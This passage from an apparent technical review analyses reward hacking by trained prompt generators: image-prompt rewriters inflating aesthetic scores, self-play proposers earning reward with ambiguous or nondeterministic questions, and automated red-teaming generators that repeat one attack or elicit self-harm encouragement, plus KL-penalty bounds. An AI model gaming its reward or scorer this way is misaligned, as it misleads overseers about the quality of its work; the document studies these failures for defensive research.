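| Fixed endings | 0.72 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.15) | 0.75 (0.12) | 0.82 (0.17) |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.96 (0.13) | 0.85 (0.13) | 0.73 (0.09) | 0.63 (0.10) |
| PAG | 0.99 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.33) | 0.88 (0.32) | 0.88 (0.32) |

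PAG leads in every column, but Yun and colleagues measured reward in a way that favours it. For each request, they generated 16 prompts and counted only the best score. Suppose two generators both have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The best of 16 will average about 0.68 for the first and 1.03 for the second. Some of PAG's lead may come from this effect, which wouldn't benefit a user who asks for a single prompt. Picking the best of 16 by score also optimises further against the same scorer.

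The pictures also vary much less than the prompts. On COCO, PAG's prompts were more than four times as diverse as Promptist's, but picture diversity was 0.21 for PAG and 0.19 for Promptist. Many different prompts evidently lead to similar pictures, so prompt diversity is a poor measure of how varied the user's pictures will be.

### A rewriter that scores its own pictures

*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one general model both to write prompts and to judge the resulting pictures, in place of a fixed aesthetic scorer. The model, an eight-billion-parameter VILA, writes eight versions of a request, and a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a picture from each. VILA then rates each picture for beauty, likely human preference and relevance. Training makes the prompt behind the best-rated picture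 more likely and the one behind the worst-rated picture less likely. The model also grades its own ratings and trains on those grades.

This creates a risk that a fixed scorer doesn't have. Because the writer and the judge share all their weights, they may miss the same flaws, and each update to the writer also changes the judge. If an update makes the model write "trending on artstation" more often and rate the resulting pictures more highly, the next round will favour the phrase even more. The score could then rise because the judge's standards have changed.

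To their credit, Yang and colleagues report results from outside scorers. PickScore, in this table, is another reward model based on human preferences.

| Stage | PickScore | Predicted aesthetics | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 20.74 | 5.50 | 0.27 |
| After imitation | 20.79 | 5.95 | 0.25 |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 20.81 | 6.31 | 0.24 |
| After two rounds | 20.86 | 6.59 | 0.24 |

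Aesthetics rose by 1.09 points, but the pictures matched the request less well. Training with the relevance rating limited this loss, since similarity fell to 0.22 without it. The scorers aren't fully independent of the training, because VILA learned to rate pictures partly from data that the training also relied on. Twenty volunteers preferred pictures from the final model to those from the imitation stage about 55% of the time. That preference is small for an aesthetic gain of 0.64 points, which suggests that much of the gain didn't matter to people.

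The judge hardly improved, agreeing with human preferences on 66.1% of test pairs before the first self-rewarding round and 66.4% after it. A version with a fixed judge reached a lower aesthetic score (6.26) at the same similarity. The feedback loop is therefore a plausible danger, but two rounds of training did not clearly produce it. However, all three of the final model's prompts printed alongside ChatGPT's mention ArtStation, including the one for "Astronaut rides horse."

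### What scorers kept out of training show

In *APE*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the best check so far on a trained rewriter. They trained two small versions of Qwen3 to rewrite requests for a frozen image model, Z-Image-turbo, with a reward that combined PickScore, CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1. They then scored the pictures with three other networks that were not part of the reward. Of the scores in the table, only CLIP similarity was used as a training reward.

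| Rewriter | CLIP similarity | Predicted aesthetics | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.283 | 5.37 | 1.06 | 3.42 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, untrained | 0.252 | 5.62 | 0.60 | 3.07 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, trained | 0.281 | 5.48 | 1.19 | 3.47 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, untrained | 0.272 | 5.56 | 0.93 | 3.37 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, trained | 0.277 | 5.50 | 1.04 | 3.48 |

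The smaller trained model did better than no rewriter on all three held-out scorers. This is good evidence that it did more than exploit the flaws of its own reward, although all these networks are built to predict human preferences and may share some errors. The larger model's result is less impressive because it scored slightly below no rewriter on ImageReward, so its training mainly undid the harm done by the untrained version.

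An aesthetic reward used alone could favour a rewriter that ignores the user. The untrained 0.6-billion-parameter rewriter ranks first in the aesthetic column but last in every other column, and it often changed the request. Given a dictionary-style definition of a bus, it described a "large, modern sedan" with a muscular driver, while the trained version kept the definition almost word for word. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring each picture only on how well it matches the original request, though its rewriter could still exploit errors in that scoring.

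Huang and colleagues also built a larger system in which several models share the rewriting. On a separate benchmark, it improved results for short requests in all eight combinations of rewriter and image model, but worsened them for long requests in four of the eight. When a request is already detailed, a rewriter has less to add and can distort more of what the user specified.

In graphic design, Deganutti and colleagues found that the training score and an outside measure diverged more clearly. Their composite reward, used in training, rose from 0.398 to 0.559 with the image model FLUX.1 and from 0.560 to 0.647 with FLUX.2. For the outside measure, one model described each design's purpose, message, audience and tone, and GPT-5.5 scored the description against the true brief. That score barely changed with FLUX.1, from 52.5 to 52.7, and fell from 65.0 to 61.6 with FLUX.2.

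Neither this paper nor *APE* describes its results as reward hacking, and the design results can be explained without it. The reward covered lettering, colours and the number of elements, which a customer may well care about, and a design can improve in these ways without conveying its message any better. The fall with FLUX.2 comes from one training run and 100 test designs, and most measures based on shared words rose slightly. Still, the composite gains don't show that the designs serve their purpose better.

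### What a frozen image model prevents

Training the image model itself against similar scorers causes more visible damage. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro with a preference scorer (HPS), an object detector, a model that checks the picture against the prompt, and a combination of the first two. HPS produced over-saturated colours, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. All the rewards produced structural faults such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

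These faults arise partly because the scorers are poor at detecting them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with a visible fault. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, an aesthetic predictor in 42%, which is worse than chance, and ImageReward in 68%, counting ties as half. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4o, training the larger version of Janus-Pro with HPS raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475. Both ratings rose for the smaller version, so the faults don't always outweigh the improvements.

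A prompt writer can't cause new kinds of distortion in this way, because the image model stays frozen. The image model will produce the same range of pictures from "a photo of a cow" after training as before, and removing the prompt writer restores the original system. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that, in a single system that handles both text and pictures, updating the visual encoder during reinforcement learning could cause artefacts and structural collapse. The researchers therefore froze the visual parts and trained only the language part.

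Other failures remain possible because the wording of a prompt can cause them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which also trains the image model directly, reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested. It treats a drift towards photorealism as another failure to detect. A rewriter could cause garbled text by adding a poster or shop sign to the prompt, and photorealism by adding the word "photorealistic". It could bring back over-saturation by adding vivid colours.

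The rewriter has only partial influence over faulty limbs. It can't make the image model worse at drawing hands, but it can write prompts for crowded scenes with many hands, and scorers that miss the faults would not penalize this. The papers on rewriters report preference and similarity scores rather than counts of such faults, so it is unclear how often this happens. The image model is protected only while it stays frozen, which is not the case in systems like PromptRL, where Wang and colleagues train it alongside the rewriter.

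## What changes when the generator is paid for the response model's failures, or when both models learn?

The prompt generators described so far score well when the response model, which is usually frozen, gives good responses or ones the scorer overrates. In automated safety testing, the generator is instead rewarded when the response model behaves badly. In self-play and co-training, the response model learns too. These changes affect which exploits earn a high reward.

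### Finding one failure and repeating it

*Red teaming* a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, ideally before users find them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) automated this search with reinforcement learning. The generator was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the response model was a frozen chatbot built from Gopher. The generator wrote questions to open a conversation, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability $r$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The generator's reward was $-\log(1-r)$.

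This reward keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain. It is 2.3 at $r = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $r = 0.99$, so going from 90% to 99% adds as much reward as going from 0 to 90%. A generator that has found one kind of question with near-certain results therefore has little incentive to try others.

Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty to preserve variety, giving it a weight of 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4 and the reward the rest. Before any training, 3.7% of the generator's questions led to flagged replies. Training with the weakest penalty raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator kept producing variants of one question. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human testers.

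The flagged replies may well have been offensive, so the classifier may not have made a mistake. The flaw is in the reward, which scores each question on its own. A thousand versions of one question can receive as much reward as a thousand different questions, although the designers learn far less from them.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with GPT-2 Large as the generator. It measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which rises as prompts share more word sequences. Supervised training on earlier prompts raised the share of flagged replies from 1.67% to 42.05%, and Self-BLEU from 37.00 to 50.96. Reinforcement learning, again with a KL penalty, then raised them to 68.91% and 59.48. More than half of the loss in variety therefore happened before reinforcement learning began. When reinforcement learning started from a weaker generator with a success rate of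 3.71%, it reached only 4.15%. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a pattern that the generator had already learned in supervised training.

### Paying for new prompts

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) changed the reward so that repetition no longer pays. Write $z$ for the generator's input, $p$ for its prompt and $r(y)$ for the classifier's score of the reply. The generator maximises the average of

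$$r(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_E \log \pi_\theta(p \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(p)$$

The third term rewards prompts that the generator rarely writes. Each $B_i$ falls as a prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones, either in wording or in meaning, which a separate language model measures. A question that gets a high reward the first time therefore gets a lower one each time the generator repeats it.

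This reward produced more varied prompts and more flagged replies than ordinary reinforcement learning did against frozen response models that follow instructions. Hong and colleagues tried several weights for the KL penalty without the novelty terms, and none gave both variety and a high success rate. A stronger penalty kept the prompts varied by keeping the generator close to a reference model that was poor at the task. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety, but much less than the novelty terms did.

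Novelty terms don't correct the classifier's mistakes, and they may lead the generator to find more kinds of mistakes, because they reward each new way of causing one. Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic reply to one prompt in 10,000, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among 10,000 replies, the classifier will flag about one toxic reply and ten harmless ones. As the chatbot gets safer, mistakes make up a larger share of the flagged replies.

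This may have happened when Hong and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. They found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier flagged as toxic, but the four examples in the main text look confused rather than toxic. One reply tells the user that, as a language model, the user can't become a doctor, and the classifier rated it 94% likely to be toxic. Another, rated 51%, denies that college football is a real activity. The paper counts these as successes and doesn't discuss whether the classifier was wrong. Four examples can't show how many of the 196 are mistakes, but all of them should have been checked before the total was used to measure the model's safety.

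Perez and colleagues had already warned that such classifiers are often inaccurate. They advised treating flagged replies as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They worried more about offensive replies the classifier misses, because a generator trained on the classifier's score gets no reward for finding them.

### Keeping the prompts realistic

A generator can also get a bad response by telling the response model exactly what to write, much as a generator in an ordinary task can put the answer in the prompt. Such a prompt shows that the response model can copy text, but gives little evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

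Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained generators to imitate a posterior distribution over prompts. In general, a posterior gives each prompt a probability proportional to

$$P(p)\, M(y \mid p)$$

where $P(p)$ is how likely the prompt was in the first place and $M(y \mid p)$ is how likely it makes the target response. An odd prompt that is 1,000 times less likely than a plain one has to be 1,000 times more effective to appear equally often. To find different kinds of prompt, Li and colleagues also used a training objective based on the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method, which searches for new ones in successive rounds.

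In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the research lab Transluce later looked for much rarer behaviours. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce's generators learned to write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including ordinary-seeming ones that led a model to encourage self-harm.

Rare behaviours are hard to train on because nearly every prompt scores zero. Transluce's solution, as its talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains, is to sample responses from a separate proposal model and compute a lower bound on how often the response model would show the behaviour. In its simplest form, such a bound looks like this. If the proposal model $q$ writes only responses that show the behaviour, then

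$$\log M(\text{behaviour} \mid p) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \left[ \log \frac{M(y \mid p)}{q(y)} \right]$$

Suppose the behaviour occurs once in a million responses. A hundred samples from the response model will almost certainly not include it, so the generator learns nothing. But if a new prompt makes the response model ten times more likely to produce each of the proposal model's responses, the bound rises by 2.3, and training can reinforce the change. The bound rises just as readily when the prompt dictates the response, so the search must also require realistic prompts.

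### Questions that score well because they are unclear

In self-play, a *proposer* (the prompt generator) writes questions, and a *solver* (the response model) learns by answering them. The proposer is meant to keep finding questions just hard enough to teach the solver something. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model plays both roles on coding tasks.

Many systems, among them *Search Self-play* (2025), pay the proposer one minus the solver's success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common version that excludes questions the solver always or never gets right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, instead pay for uncertainty. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer serves as the label. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match this label, the proposer earns

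$$1 - 2\,\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree.

Neither reward distinguishes hard questions from bad ones. The table gives four invented examples. The difficulty reward uses the proposer's own answer as the answer key.

| Question | Ten answers | Difficulty reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
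| What is 17 + 25? | All say 42 | 0 | 0 |
| A hard but clear problem | 7 right, 3 wrong | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| How many days are in February? (key: 28) | 5 say 28, 5 say 29 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tom gives away 3 apples. How many are left? (key: 7) | 1 says 7, 3 say 5, the rest vary | 0.9 | 0.6 |

R-Zero gives the ambiguous question about February the highest possible reward, and the unanswerable one about apples scores highest on difficulty. Using the proposer's answer as the answer key doesn't help. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no inherent reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's.

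Before training the solver, R-Zero keeps only the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. Huang and colleagues say this also serves as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. But a question with two plausible readings can easily split the answers five to five, in the middle of that range. All three of the harder questions in the table would pass the filter.

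### R-Zero's labels over four rounds

R-Zero improved the solver at first. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.57 to about 49. Questions from an untrained proposer raised it only to 45.01, so training the proposer helped. Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. The table shows the share of labels that agreed with answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, two outside models.

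| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The questions may have become harder. A saved copy of the solver from the first round matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of that round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. However, the same drop would appear if the questions had become less clear. GPT-4o gives one answer to the February question, so the comparison counts the other answer as wrong. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to read the questions and count the faulty ones.

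Bad labels don't fully explain the later decline either. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter solver started getting worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the larger one was still improving at 48.8%. They suggest that models trained only on their own output may also lose variety or amplify their biases. A version in which one model played both roles did worse. It peaked in the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its labels were correct.

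### Checking the question before paying for it

One remedy is to give faulty questions no reward. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains on optimisation problems, which conventional software can solve. Its proposer's reward is the product of three factors. The validity factor is zero for a malformed problem, so difficulty can't make up for the flaw. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a successor to R-Zero, shows the proposer examples written by people and mixes human questions into the training data.

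*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of such a check and of changing the reward. A four-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict what they print. Its accuracy was about 14% before training. In three runs, a gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same output when run again, and accuracy reached 67% to 71%. In four runs without the gate, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward compared the solver's prediction with the program's real output. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on random ordering or other chance factors, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

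It is less clear how much leakage such a gate can tolerate. When it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy barely changed (66.8% against 67.4%), but at 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. In another run, a 5% leak introduced after 150 clean steps left accuracy at 48.1% instead of 68.6%. These results are hard to reconcile unless runs vary a great deal, so it would be unwise to treat a 5% leak as harmless. Such a gate also needs a task that a computer can run, and the question about February is not that kind of task.

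In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Over long runs, the proposer still learned to exploit its reward by writing valid but artificially complicated problems that didn't help the solver. They gave the model an additional role as a guide, which scores problems on how natural they are and how relevant they are to problems the solver can't yet solve. After 200 rounds, their seven-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. However, the guide is also a judge, so a proposer might eventually learn to exploit it too.

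Other researchers have changed what the proposer is rewarded for. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer according to the direction in which training on a task moves the solver. This is closer to what the designers want, since a question that only confuses the solver shouldn't move it in a useful direction.

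### Hints for a model that is also learning

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, extended self-play to open-ended requests, where no verifier can check the response. Their proposer writes a question and a hint, which makes it a closer relative of an ordinary prompt generator. The response model answers without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the average drop in log-probability of each token in that answer when the hint is added:

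$$\delta = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log M(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log M(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t}) \Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the tokens of the answer. The response model then trains to prefer answers it generated with the hint to those it generated without it.

Huang and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is large only if the question is hard and the hint supplies something the model lacks. But the formula measures change rather than improvement. For example, the hint "reply in French" would make an English answer far less likely. If its average token became ten times less probable, $\delta$ would be 2.3, even though the hint taught the model nothing about the question.

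The system has some protection against this. The proposer loses 0.03 points for every 100 characters a hint runs past 200, and it is also penalized for repetitive questions. More importantly, the response model trains only on the half of the examples with the lowest $\delta$, so the hint about French would probably drop out, but a milder hint such as "use a formal tone" could get through. The trained response models improved on outside tests, by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and 5.21 on competition mathematics, so at least some of the hints must have been useful.

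### Specifications that raise a shared score

In the most cooperative arrangement, both sides benefit from the same high score. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Training Data and Policy in RLHF*, have a model write *specifications*, short guidelines that it adds to its own training prompts. It then learns to give the resulting responses without them. The system chooses among specifications by

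$$\text{UCB}(S) = \bar R(S) + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n(S)}}$$

where $\bar R(S)$ is the average reward-model score of responses written under specification $S$, $n(S)$ is how often the system has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of trials. The second term gives rarely tried specifications a chance. The specification writer has no separate training of its own, but it is the same model as the one that learns to respond, so its weights change too.

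Training used 2,000 prompts about safety, and testing used XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and safe requests that sound dangerous. The score is 100 minus both the percentage of safe requests that the model refuses and the percentage of unsafe requests that it fulfils.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | With specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
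| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |

This measure shows gains over ordinary training but slightly overstates them. For Qwen3-4B, refusals of safe requests fell by 2.4 percentage points, but full answers rose by only 0.8. The other 1.6 points became partial answers, which the score counts as no worse than full ones. The 4B and 7B models have identical results for every category of safe request and for fulfilled unsafe requests, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

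In Yu and colleagues' design, the reward model is given only the original request, without the specification. This stops a specification from replacing the request with an easier one, but a specification can still call for a style that the reward model overrates, such as a reassuring tone. Training would then teach the model to use that style without being asked. Yu and colleagues say that their design prevents reward hacking, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the method offers no protection if the reward model is open to exploitation.

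There is no direct evidence that this happened. The published training curves cover only 30 steps, and they show the score from the same reward model that chose the specifications. GPT-4's ratings give indirect evidence that the responses are better than those from ordinary training. For Qwen2.5-7B, they beat the original model's responses 65.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% after ordinary training. But GPT-4 may favor the same style. A better test would be to publish the winning specifications and have people rate whether the responses are more useful.

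### When an exploit disappears and when it spreads

When the response model learns too, an exploit may stop producing reward. Suppose R-Zero's solver is asked how many days February has, and 28 wins the vote among its answers by a narrow margin. The solver then trains on that label until it answers 28 every time, and the proposer no longer gets any reward for the question. The proposer has to find another ambiguous question, but there are plenty, and the solver still hasn't learned to account for leap years.

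Other exploits increase both models' rewards, so training does not steer either model away from them. In some of Pu and colleagues' runs, the solver was rewarded for agreeing with other copies of itself, while the proposer's reward was one minus the solver's accuracy. If a program's output is unpredictable and all 16 copies of the solver answer "0", the solver gets the full reward for agreement, and the proposer also gets its full reward if the real output is something else. Without the gate, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew to almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps.

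Using the programs' real outputs to measure accuracy for the proposer sped up this collapse. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's copies to agree. Giving the proposer better information therefore didn't make up for the solver's bad reward.

An exploit can also stop earning reward because the response model has adopted it. If G-Zero's response model trains on enough answers written under the hint "use a formal tone", it will become formal without the hint. The proposer then gets no reward for the hint because it no longer changes the answers, but removing the proposer no longer restores the original style.

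## Does a KL penalty prevent it?

A KL penalty discourages exploits that the reference generator would rarely write. It does much less against exploits in ordinary English, and it penalizes unusual good prompts as strongly as unusual bad ones. Most prompt generators are trained with this penalty, but there seems to be no published comparison of the same generator trained with and without it. The case for using it here therefore rests mostly on theory and results from other kinds of model.

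### What a penalised generator converges to

Write $\bar r(x,p)$ for the average score of prompt $p$ on input $x$, as before, and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. For a single input, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_p \pi(p \mid x)\, \bar r(x,p) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible generator multiplies each prompt's reference probability by an exponential of its score, the same weighting that PAG aims for:

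$$\pi^*(p \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)\; e^{\,\bar r(x,p)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for $\bar r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the generator, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

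Suppose the reference generator writes one exploiting prompt with probability 0.001. The prompt scores 1.0, but its answers are worth only 0.2. All other prompts score 0.6, and their answers are worth 0.6. The table shows the optimum at four values of $\beta$, with KL divergence in nats.

| $\beta$ | Use of the exploit | Average score | True quality | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
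| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 6.9 |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 turns the exploit from an occasional fault into the generator's main strategy. The exploit reaches 50% at about $\beta = 0.058$, which is its advantage in score (0.4) divided by the logarithm of the odds against it (log 999, or 6.9). Rarity gives limited protection because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds. An exploit a thousand times rarer would still reach 50% at $\beta = 0.029$.

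Preventing a common exploit takes a much stronger penalty. If the reference generator already writes "answer with complete confidence" in 10% of its prompts, and the scorer overrates the results by the same 0.4, the optimal generator at $\beta = 0.1$ uses the phrase in 86% of its prompts.

The true quality of the answers doesn't appear in the formula. If the rare prompt really deserved its score of 1.0, the optimum would still give it the same probability, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 would lose most of a real improvement. Choosing $\beta$ well requires separate evidence about quality.

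### Why the same β can be strong or weak

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. *StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) multiplies accuracy by ten in its reward for classification tasks, so a gain of 0.4 in accuracy adds four points. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would hardly offset that increase.

GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation but usually doesn't divide the KL penalty, so on the original scale of the scores, the penalty's effective weight is $\beta$ times the standard deviation. Batorski and colleagues list a $\beta$ of 0.04 for PRL, and $\beta$ is GRPO's usual symbol for the KL weight. For four prompts that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the effective weight is then about 0.007. If the last score is 0.51 instead, it is less than 0.0002. The penalty is thus weakest when the scores are nearly equal, which is also when GRPO magnifies small differences most.

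Training may also stop long before it reaches the optimum. Among the 12,800 prompts that Singhal and colleagues used to train RLPE, an exploit with a probability of 0.001 would appear about 13 times if its probability stayed the same, and a much rarer one might never appear. A short run can therefore avoid reward hacking even without a KL penalty, so its success is weak evidence of what a longer run would do.

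### Drift in prompts, drift in responses, and edits

There are three different things that a designer might limit:

- *Prompt drift* is the KL divergence between the trained generator's prompts and the reference generator's, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is what the usual penalty measures.
- *Response drift* is the divergence between the induced response distributions, $D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}})$. It measures how much the system's behaviour has changed.
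- The *edit count* is the number of words that differ between an old prompt and a new one.

With a shared frozen response model, response drift can't exceed prompt drift. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which says that passing two distributions through the same random process can't make them easier to tell apart. The proof takes two steps. Consider a prompt together with the response it produces. The trained system gives the pair a probability of $\pi_\theta(p \mid x)\, M(y \mid x,p)$ and the reference system gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)\, M(y \mid x,p)$. The response model's factor cancels in the ratio, so the divergence between the pairs is just the prompt drift. The same divergence also splits by response:

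$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(p \mid x,y) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x,y)\big)$$

The last term measures how much the two systems differ in the prompts that lead to a given response. It is never negative, so response drift can't exceed prompt drift.

The cancellation fails if the response model is also being trained, as in PromptRL. That training can change its responses to an unchanged prompt, and a penalty on the prompt writer doesn't limit how much.

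The inequality also allows prompt drift without response drift. Suppose the reference generator writes "Classify this review" and "Label this review" equally often, while the trained one always writes the first. Prompt drift is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If both prompts produce the same distribution of responses, response drift is zero, but the generator is still penalized. A penalty on response drift would not penalize this harmless rewording, but it is hard to compute because it requires averaging the response model's probabilities over all the prompts the generator might write.

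A limit on edits gives no comparable guarantee. If a response model labels a positive review "positive" 99% of the time, and adding the word "not" to the instruction reverses these odds, that one edit causes a response drift of 4.5 nats. For a model that is right 99.99% of the time, the same reversal is a drift of 9.2 nats. Wahi notes that a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but that this doesn't give a useful numerical bound on the change in behaviour.

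Small edits to a search query can have large effects. In *RaFe*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to rewrite questions for a search engine, which takes the place of the response model. The rewriter turned "what is the cross on a letter t called?" into a question about the "cross-like symbol" on the letter. Mao and colleagues cite this as a case where slightly different wording can lead the search towards symbols and crosses in general. A person comparing the two questions would probably have approved the change.

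### Choosing the final prompt afterwards

The penalty measures the generator's average drift during training, but designers may choose the final prompt in a separate step. Kong and colleagues tested a version of PRewrite that samples ten prompts from the trained generator and keeps the one that scores best on a development set. Picking the best of $n$ samples moves a distribution by at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, a bound Wahi cites from Beirami and colleagues. For ten prompts the bound is 1.4 nats, measured from the trained generator, not from the reference.

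If the system will use a single fixed prompt $p$, that prompt's distance from the reference generator is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(p)$. A prompt that the reference would write once in a million attempts is 13.8 nats away, even if the trained generator's average drift is much smaller. A low KL at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the selected prompt is ordinary.

### How much protection a KL limit guarantees

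A limit on drift does give a worst-case guarantee about the proxy gap. Let $w$ be the range of the scorer's error, meaning its largest overestimate minus its lowest value, which may be an underestimate. If training moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from some responses to others, the average error changes by at most $w\delta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that $\delta$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Together with the data-processing inequality, this gives

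$$|\Delta g| \;\le\; w \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}})} \;\le\; w \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the example with the exploiting prompt, the scorer's error is 0.8 for the exploit and 0 for everything else, so $w = 0.8$ if all responses to a given prompt are equally good. At $\beta = 0.1$ the bound limits the widening of the gap to 0.22, and the gap actually widens by 0.04. At $\beta = 0.05$ the bound is 1.21, which is useless because the gap can't widen by more than 0.8.

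The bound sets no limit once the divergence $D$ exceeds 2 nats, because the square root is then greater than one. A sharper inequality replaces that square root with $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$, but this is already 0.93 at 2 nats, so it hardly helps.

Two nats is very little for a whole prompt, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Kwon and colleagues allow prompts of up to 150 tokens, and a prompt of that length reaches the limit with an average drift of 0.013 nats per token. Any training that changes long prompts noticeably will probably exceed the limit. Beyond that point this guarantee no longer applies, though the penalty might still help in practice.

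The *chi-squared divergence*, which sums $(\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{ref}})^2 / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all prompts, would penalize rare exploits far more than KL divergence does. Raising the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 1 gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999. The proxy gap can change by at most the standard deviation of the scorer's error under the reference generator, multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the example, this bound is exact for every value of $\beta$. The drawback is the same as with KL but larger, since an equally rare prompt that is truly excellent would be penalized just as heavily as the exploit.

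### Scores with no upper limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while its true quality stays about the same.

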